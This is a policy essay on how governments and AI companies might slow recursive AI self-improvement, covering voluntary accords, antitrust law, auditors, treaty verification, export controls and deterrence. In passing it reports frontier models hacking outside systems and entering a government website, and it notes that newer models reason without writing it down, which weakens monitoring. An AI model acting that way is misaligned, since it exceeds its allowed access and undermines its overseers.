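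The text, headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fits on one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems.
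2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

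Those commitments don't limit the speed of AI development. They include no waiting period, no cap on computing power for research and no level of capability at which training must stop. The duty to fix problems comes closest to a limit, but a company can fix a problem while it trains the next model. Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown two weeks earlier and Amodei had called for one, so a text that both would sign was unlikely to settle whether to slow down.

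The Accord could still reduce the risk at any given speed. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the second layer would not have been enough, because executives can ignore it. Reports to independent directors might have helped if the directors had been willing to overrule management.

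Two critics object that nobody outside the companies has power over the arrangement. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026). Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for ignoring them. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

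The Accord also doesn't cover companies that didn't sign it, such as the start-up Recursive Superintelligence. If the six signatories did slow down, a firm like this could recruit their impatient researchers.

### Antitrust law

The companies may have had a legal reason to avoid the subject of speed. Amodei says that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging". The main challenge is probably antitrust law, which is meant to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less.

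In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies face fines of up to $100 million, executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to use a new model for research for 60 days, their customers would wait longer for better products than if the companies competed. Prosecutors could call the agreement a conspiracy to hold back innovation.

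Two precedents suggest how an antitrust case against an agreement to restrain AI self-improvement might go. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled and accepted a ban on such agreements. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether that was true, because the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful.

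The second case is awkward for AI companies because their argument would be much the same. They could reply that they were agreeing on safety, not price, and a court might well view that more favorably. But few general counsels would advise a company to risk treble damages on that argument.

There are several ways round the problem:

- **Acting separately.** Antitrust law forbids agreements, but a company may slow down on its own, and its rivals may independently decide to copy it.
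- **Agreeing on safety standards.** Courts usually weigh the benefits of a common technical standard against its effect on competition. A rule about how to test a model is safer in this respect than a rule about when to train one.
- **Asking the government for a rule.** Competitors may lobby together, even for a law that would reduce competition. The July statement did nothing riskier than this.
- **Getting official clearance.** The Justice Department can state in a letter that it doesn't intend to sue over a planned agreement. The letter doesn't bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.
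- **Using the Defense Production Act.** This law gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors for national defence. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic so that competitors could coordinate medical supplies.
- **Passing a statute.** If Congress orders every company to wait 60 days, nobody has to agree to anything.

The president's signature on the Accord does not replace any of these. An agreement under the Defense Production Act, for example, has to follow formal rules, and the Attorney General has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work.

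Antitrust law also discourages conditional promises, which would work best in an assurance game. A company that announces it will slow down if its rivals do comes close to proposing an agreement, and American regulators have sometimes treated even a public invitation to collude as illegal. An unconditional slowdown is legally safer, but the company bears the disadvantage alone. Anthropic made a conditional promise of this kind in June, then took a step to slow down unconditionally in November.

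### What a statute could add

A law would remove the antitrust problem and also bind companies that never signed an agreement, including start-ups that don't exist yet. It would still apply after a company changed its mind, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its pledge to pause. It could also let officials demand records and impose penalties.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation. The Accord goes some way towards the first three, although only as voluntary commitments:

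| Amodei's principle | Closest commitment in the Accord |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | Internal monitoring of capabilities and alignment |
| Testing and auditing | Internal and external checks on the controls |
| Embedded evaluators | An external evaluator, with no guaranteed level of access |
| Speed limits to prevent full RSI | None |
| Pacing the frontier | None |

The first three principles would reveal what companies are doing, but only the last two would slow them down. If Congress simply turned the Accord into law, a possibility its signatories mention, companies would therefore become more open, but this wouldn't delay the Singularity unless the information persuaded somebody to act.

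Penalties have to be large to change the behaviour of companies this rich. A company profits from breaking a rule whenever the gain is greater than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If it expects to gain $1 billion from secretly using a new model for research, and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the fine must exceed $2 billion to deter it. That helps explain why Sanders and Casar included prison sentences and the dissolution of companies in their bill to ban superintelligence.

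California's penalties are far smaller. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, is one of the few laws that apply to AI-driven research. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. The law doesn't limit how fast the research can go. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a developer that broke the law could lose more from bad publicity than from fines.

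Even a mandatory test can have little force. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), criticises a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement's force would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute suggests that, with about five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new industry of private assessors.

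A test before release also comes too late to restrain self-improvement, because the developer may already have used the model in research for months. The powers that the government has used so far have the same limitation. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These cases show that the government can hold back a frontier product quickly. But closing a model to customers doesn't stop its developer from using it internally, and even frees some chips for research, so a limit on self-improvement has to apply inside the laboratory.

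Such a law is unlikely under the present administration. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) describes the vice president as preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Congress could pass a law anyway, but it would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Embedded evaluators

Any shared limit, voluntary or legal, needs someone to check that companies observe it. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They would verify that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

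Evaluators of this kind could check a waiting period by searching a frontier laboratory's computer logs, which record the model each job calls, for research jobs that used a model less than 14 days old. They would check a cap on computing power by comparing the company's accounts with the actual use of its chips. Neither check establishes why an engineer ran a particular job, but an evaluator who can question the engineer is better able to judge than one who sees only a written report.

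Evaluators also need to detect breaches quickly, because a company could secretly do a good deal of AI self-improvement in six months. If evaluators have a 20% chance of noticing a breach in any given month, a company has a 26% chance of hiding it for six months. If the monthly chance is 50%, the company's chance falls to under 2%. Evaluators who are on site every day would therefore be much better than ones who visit occasionally.

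A joint slowdown also requires each company's rivals to learn what the evaluator found. Under the Accord, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board, which does not reassure competitors. Publication helps only if the company allows enough of the findings to be released, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show that a company may not.

Evaluators could publish much less and still provide the assurance. A statement of whether a company observed the limit this month would reveal no trade secrets. It also wouldn't tell rivals how capable the company's AI is. In some of the models by Armstrong and colleagues, sharing that information makes racing more dangerous. Publishing less would also lower the antitrust risk, since competitors who exchange detailed research plans invite suspicion.

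Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for public authorities and the bank has to let them in, while an AI company invites its evaluators and could stop inviting them after an unwelcome report. So Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators too, and the same requirement would protect the evaluators at Anthropic.

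### Whether the leaders would write the rules for themselves

A slowdown designed by the leading companies could serve their own interests. Amodei says critics already accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it shapes regulation to its own advantage. His September essay gives these critics some support, since he argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown may even raise profits if every company keeps its market position and spends less on competing, which is the usual reason for forming a cartel.

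The charge that leading companies want regulation to protect their position is more plausible for some rules than for others. Audits, risk assessments and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so they burden the small one more unless the law exempts it. A limit on frontier models has the opposite effect. Amodei's waiting period would cover only models that advance the frontier, so a company trailing by six months could use its newest model at once and gain on the leader. A leader that wanted to protect its position would do better with a rule freezing each company's research computing at its present level, because companies with fewer chips could then never catch up.

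A company can also support a rule out of both sincere concern and self-interest, and then we can learn little from its motives about whether the rule is good. A law requiring seat belts benefits passengers, and it may also benefit carmakers that already fit them.

However it is drafted, an American statute can reach American companies and foreign ones that do business in the United States, but not a laboratory in China that trains its models at home. Commenting on the July statement, Ilya Sutskever, the head of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, said that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse. Three days after the Accord, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). If foreign developers can manage only 70% of the American pace by themselves, American companies can slow down considerably without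 losing their lead. If foreign developers can match that pace, the American companies gain three months however they arrange the slowdown.

### What has slowed since September

Anthropic has made the clearest changes, most notably the postponed training run and the 14-day wait, but it decided on them alone. The September calls have not led to a joint limit on the pace of research.

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The pause came before Amodei's essay, and OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Its research did not seem to slow over the summer either. In mid-August, its researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. On the day Brockman signed the Accord, OpenAI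 presented a range of new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant.

The head of Google DeepMind agreed with Amodei in September, but Google then released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn. These releases are weak evidence about the pace of self-improvement, because companies can release models faster while slowing their research. METR's measurements are better evidence, and they show progress speeding up.

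Those measurements mostly reflect decisions developers made before September. Frontier training runs take months, and Anthropic's postponed run won't begin until January, so its delay can't yet have affected any model METR has tested. The lack of a measured slowdown by December therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's restraint has failed. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei, but their agreement has not led to any shared limit whose effects could appear later.

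## International agreements, verification and countries that refuse

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He expected any such slowdown to fail because authoritarian countries would not join in, but he now asks Congress to slow the whole American AI industry.

### The authoritarian-states objection

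Amodei's argument in January ran roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI has enormous economic and military value.
2. Nobody has a meaningful way to enforce an agreement not to build it.
3. So nobody could convince authoritarian states to stop.
4. So if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going".
5. Democracies have to stay ahead of those countries to avoid subjugation.
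6. So democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

He did see room for a "slight moderation". Democracies would deny authoritarian states chips and the equipment to make them, which would hold those states back for a few years. The democracies could then use some of their longer lead to build AI more carefully.

A country that refuses is a harder problem than a reckless company, because nobody can safely shut down the laboratories of a nuclear-armed state the way a government can shut down a company. An agreement may be unenforceable with today's diplomacy and inspection methods, but both could improve. Even if authoritarian countries kept going, they might progress much more slowly with fewer chips and no new American models to copy.

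Other critics question whether democracies have to stay ahead. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, while other countries should care whether it is aggressive. The distinction is fair, but a government with overwhelming military power might become more aggressive. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a catastrophic loss of control would harm members and non-members of such a coalition alike, which means that a lead over China would not protect Americans from an out-of-control American AI.

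Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing because they think rival states would gain more from cooperating than from competing for dominance. In a later paper with Rendall, they add that at most one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States. They also share Katzke and Futerman's fear that a race could start a war.

Much of the disagreement is about how bad an authoritarian victory would be compared with losing control of AI. Suppose that a slowdown in the democracies makes a loss of control 8 percentage points less likely, but makes lasting dominance by an authoritarian state 20 points more likely. The slowdown is worthwhile for anyone who considers such dominance less than 40% as bad as losing control. Someone who expects a loss of control to kill everybody may accept that trade, unless they consider permanent tyranny nearly as bad as extinction.

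During the year, Amodei stopped treating a Chinese refusal as certain. In September, he made coordination with authoritarian governments the third step of his plan, "to the extent this is possible". In November, he asked the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

### China's position

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government would consider restraint. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, on his visit to Washington in September, said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. A safety framework that Chinese regulators revised in September 2025 lists loss of control among the risks. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is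 mainly about using AI throughout the economy, not reaching superintelligence.

Prominent Chinese scientists signed the 2024 call for a red line against AI that improves itself without human approval. They include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

But none of the official documents contains a promise to slow down. A country that is behind would also gain from the leader's caution, so its calls for caution are weak evidence that it would be cautious itself. Chinese companies compete hard. Alibaba has a plan for superintelligence, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is close behind the best public American models.

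China's purchases of chips are also hard to interpret. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sees few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence. He thinks China is trying to build its own chips and is probably many years behind. A government determined above all to reach superintelligence first would presumably buy every good chip it could get. But a government preparing for a long race might buy few foreign chips so that nobody could cut off its supply.

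The Chinese government may see the United States as the holdout. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission that recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and they quote Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese official who proposed restraint would therefore hear the objection about the Americans that Amodei raises about China, that they would keep going. Both governments could prefer a joint slowdown and still race if neither believed the other wanted one.

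### A draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a joint stop comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. An executive council, at first with only those two countries as members, would govern the agreement.

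The draft limits training by the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform:

| Size of a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

This is much stricter than Amodei's speed limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models but could not train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

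Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, informants and inspections, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. The draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

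Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore offer non-members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that still refused would face sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt that country's development of superintelligence.

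These measures would probably work against a country that imports its chips and depends on trade with the coalition. They would be much less effective against China or the United States, which is why the draft depends on both joining from the start. It therefore answers Amodei's objection only if the Chinese government wants to join.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up useful AI and America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. American voters may be more willing than their government. An October poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, though that is a much weaker view than support for a halt that might last decades.

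When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they warned that further AI progress could make it less effective. The draft is meant to halt AI progress before AI can automate AI research. The best models now do much of the routine work of that research, so a treaty that allowed their continued use would have to include monitoring of what they are used for.

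### What inspectors could count

A large training run needs many expensive chips in one place or closely connected, and they use a lot of electricity. Suppose that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum at low precision. The table shows how long a group of them would take to reach the draft's two limits:

| Chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
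|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

With cooling and other equipment, 16 H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as a public car charger, so nobody would notice them from their electricity use. Intelligence agencies might well notice 10,000 H100s, which draw about 14 megawatts, as much as a small town. The limit of 16 chips makes sense because a group that small could escape detection but would need two years to complete a training run of the forbidden size.

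Verification is weakest for chips that already exist. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors located 99.9% of them, 10,000 would still be missing. A government that gathered those chips in one place could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take over three years. A low limit therefore gives inspectors some margin for error, because a government that cheated could slightly exceed it without coming near the largest training runs.

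Inspectors also have to establish what the chips they find are doing. Scher and colleagues would start by distinguishing training new models from running existing ones. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might later do some of this monitoring with fewer inspections, but they still need to be developed.

### What they would struggle to see

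AI also improves through better algorithms, and researchers can discover many of those with very few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

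Two facts help the inspectors. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to reach the frontier. Second, few people have the necessary skills. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, so governments could interview many of them and offer rewards and asylum to those who report secret projects.

Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research. Some, such as informants, search warrants and sting operations, are meant to find secret projects. Others, such as resident auditors, advance registration of research plans and AI systems that screen code, would apply to known AI companies. An AI screener could report a violation without showing the inspectors any trade secrets. But the inspectors would have to know that it had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it, and trust it not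 to sabotage the inspection.

Scher's main contribution is to show that these methods would give inspectors many partly independent chances to catch cheating. If ten fully independent methods each had a 20% chance of exposing a secret project, the project would have about an 11% chance of escaping them all. Scher does not claim that the methods would be sufficient. Some are not ready for use, some may prove undesirable, and the paper leaves open which research an agreement should forbid.

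### Why a limit on self-improvement is harder to verify

Inspectors can check a limit on training size using the number of chips and how long they ran. A limit on self-improvement is harder to check because it depends on the purpose of the work. An AI agent that fixes a bank's software and one that improves a training program may run on the same chips and use about the same electricity. To tell them apart, an inspector has to see the work itself, which companies and governments will be reluctant to show.

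Amodei's waiting period is easier to verify than a general limit because it depends on the model's age. One of Scher's 28 methods is to restrict chips to running approved models. If that worked, an agency could withhold approval from each new model until its wait was over. But this would block every use of the model until then, as annawang's proposal would, because a chip cannot detect what a model is being used for.

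AI systems that do research are also harder to find than human researchers, because developers can copy them at will and smaller models can run on consumer hardware. A project that uses AI in place of people has fewer potential informants. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. A project with 1,000 people then has almost no chance of staying secret for a year, one with 100 people has a 37% chance, and one with 20 people and thousands of AI agents has an 82% chance.

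Self-improvement should be easier to detect once it is fast enough to be dangerous, because thousands of AI agents running experiments day and night need many chips, as does the final training of a much better model. Controls on chips therefore also restrict self-improvement, but they would not reveal the early, slow stages in which a small group looks for better methods. Stopping those stages by agreement would require informants and inspectors inside laboratories.

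On the other hand, inspectors can read everything an AI agent writes while it does research. Few people would object to this, though it would be a serious intrusion if the researcher were human. This monitoring is less useful than it was, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Even a perfectly enforced limit on training size weakens as algorithms improve. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, the council would have to lower its limit about a hundredfold within five years, to 10²² FLOP, to keep capabilities from rising. Sixteen H100s outside any monitored facility can reach that lower limit in a week.

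That calculation assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the present rate and that the improvements will help small training runs as much as large ones. Scher cites evidence that some of the most important innovations work better in large training runs, so the limit might last longer. But it would not last for decades without restrictions on research.

Imperfect research restrictions could still help. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold gain in efficiency would take between 50 and 500 years instead of five. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it is hard to know how it would apply if AI systems did the research, since the threat of prison wouldn't deter them. A few people with many AI agents might do as much research as a whole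 company does now.

Limits on research and limits on chips protect each other. Research limits keep the threshold on computing power from becoming obsolete, and chip limits keep small groups from testing and using what they discover. A treaty that restricted only training would be easier to verify, but it would gain years rather than decades.

### Export controls

If a country refuses to join an agreement, others can still try to slow it down. The United States already tries to slow China by restricting exports of advanced chips. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, said that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) also treats chips as the most important ingredient in AI development. Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls, which hold back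 its Chinese competitors, but MIRI's draft is based on the same view of chips.

Chinese companies have partly avoided these controls by renting chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026, the Commerce Department tried to stop this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that "remote access has been curtailed".

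The rule could have a large effect. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each release brought as much progress as before, Moonshot's pace would halve. American companies could then halve their own pace without losing their lead over Moonshot, which would delay the frontier by six months for every year they did so. But a company that wants the rule repealed has a reason to exaggerate the damage, and Moonshot might find ways to use fewer chips.

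The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is much more sceptical of such controls. It traces them partly to the assumption that whoever first builds something like AGI wins, which also helps drive the race. Controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, the controls will have gained some years but caused a permanent loss of influence.

The November rule may slow Chinese self-improvement, but it may also make a future agreement harder to verify. A data centre in Malaysia that rents chips to a Chinese company could keep records and admit inspectors. If the company moves the same work to Chinese-made chips in China, outsiders will find that work much harder to see.

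Export controls can also help bring about an agreement, but only if the United States would be willing to relax them. If China faces the same controls whether or not it accepts limits on AI, they give it no reason to accept any. MIRI's draft rewards countries that join. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while "holding the line" on export controls. That protects the American lead but removes one of the most valuable things the United States could offer.

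### Limits on distillation

Followers can also catch up by distilling the leaders' models. AI companies can forbid this in their terms of service, block suspicious accounts and refuse customers from certain countries. Chhabra testified that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only frontier company to exclude firms whose majority owners are based in restricted regions such as China, wherever the firms themselves are located.

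Limits on distillation are hard to enforce because it can look like ordinary use. A company that needed 10 million answers could spread its requests over 20,000 accounts and send only 500 from each. It could also buy access through a firm in another country. Stricter checks would catch more of this but would also inconvenience honest customers, including academics who study how models behave.

A company can almost completely prevent others from distilling a new model by not selling access to it. Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models has this effect, but it also forgoes revenue, keeps useful products from the public, and adds to the imbalance of power that Jeremy Howard objected to.

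Limits on distillation matter most while the leaders are still moving, because followers have nothing better to copy once the leaders stop.

### Deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed deterring holdouts by threatening sabotage. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. Those rivals might begin with spying and secret cyberattacks on training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Expecting this, states would not make such a bid.

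Hendrycks and colleagues think that something like this situation already exists, because a state that feared for its survival would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence. They want governments to make the situation more stable, for instance by stating clearly what would provoke a response and by building data centres far from cities. The threat of sabotage can work without trust or a treaty, so it might restrain a government that would never admit inspectors. It also applies to the United States, since China could sabotage an American project for the same reasons.

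Deterrence still depends on knowing what the other side is doing, and Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. If the decisive progress came from better algorithms on existing chips, rivals might have no unusual construction to detect and little time to respond.

A state might also attack by mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is secretly trying to build superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency would detect a real attempt 90% of the time but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 32% of alarms would then be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that was making no such attempt. Waiting for certainty, however, might mean acting too late.

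Either mistake could be disastrous between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues warn that uncertainty about AI could lead each side to believe it would win a war. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already compromised its systems. Threats would also encourage states to hide and scatter their chips, making inspections harder.

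Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that carefully designed deterrence might be a better alternative to racing. Deterrence seems most useful as a supplement to an agreement, because inspectors could then investigate an alarm before anyone attacked. MIRI's coalition would reserve the option to disrupt a project but try inspections and sanctions first.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed on very little of this, but they have started to talk. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The main difference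 is that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI".

The channel is modelled loosely on Cold War hotlines and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that during an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. Australia is an American ally, but if a model had done the same to a Chinese ministry, officials there might have taken it for an attack, and a quick explanation from Washington would have been valuable.

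The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by EconoTimes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that without shared criteria, either side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but China's public summary did not mention this.

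When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The agreement restricts one use of AI, but neither it nor the incident channel limits the speed of development. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead.

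Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, note that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more positive, and told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to make relations more durably stable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Officials who regularly discuss incidents might find it easier to discuss inspections later. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

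### The heads of state's call

Other governments have asked for more. On September 21, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) appeared with the names of leaders and foreign ministers from Europe, Africa, Asia, Australia and Canada. By the next day, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had joined, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. They made three requests:

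- Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- Members of the United Nations should consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

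The third request comes closest to restraint, because an institution that can verify thresholds could later enforce them. But the signatories ask only that states "explore" creating one, and they do not ask anyone to slow down. Brakel responded to the call in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, asking for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, which the call did not include.

The United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers, were not among the original signatories. Some of the signatories have influence over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany supplies the optics for those machines. The Dutch and German governments could put pressure on chipmakers everywhere by making exports of this equipment conditional on inspections, which the call does not propose, but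 they would risk retaliation from Washington and Beijing.

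## What earlier scientific moratoria show

Scientists and governments have held back technologies before, often despite the objection that someone less careful would continue. Five such attempts resemble a limit on self-improving AI in some way. Several had holdouts, but the holdouts did not always undo the restraint.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus was known to cause tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that another biologist telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object, and that Berg postponed the experiment that autumn.

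In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the main technique and would also have to stop these experiments.

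The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and voted overwhelmingly to resume the work with safeguards. The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the meeting's statement as interim rules. The NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978.

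Berg, the main organiser of the recombinant DNA moratorium, writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that it was "universally observed" despite widespread consternation among scientists. However, he could not have known about secret work. The historian Matthew Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in a secret biological weapons programme (*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 2025). Soviet biologists were far behind in genetics, so they may not have been able to do the forbidden experiments.

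Berg thinks the pause succeeded because the scientists doing the experiments raised the alarm themselves, and because they settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed. They also wanted to write the rules before somebody else did. On the last evening, a panel of lawyers frightened them by warning that they could be sued and that the secretary of labor could regulate their laboratories.

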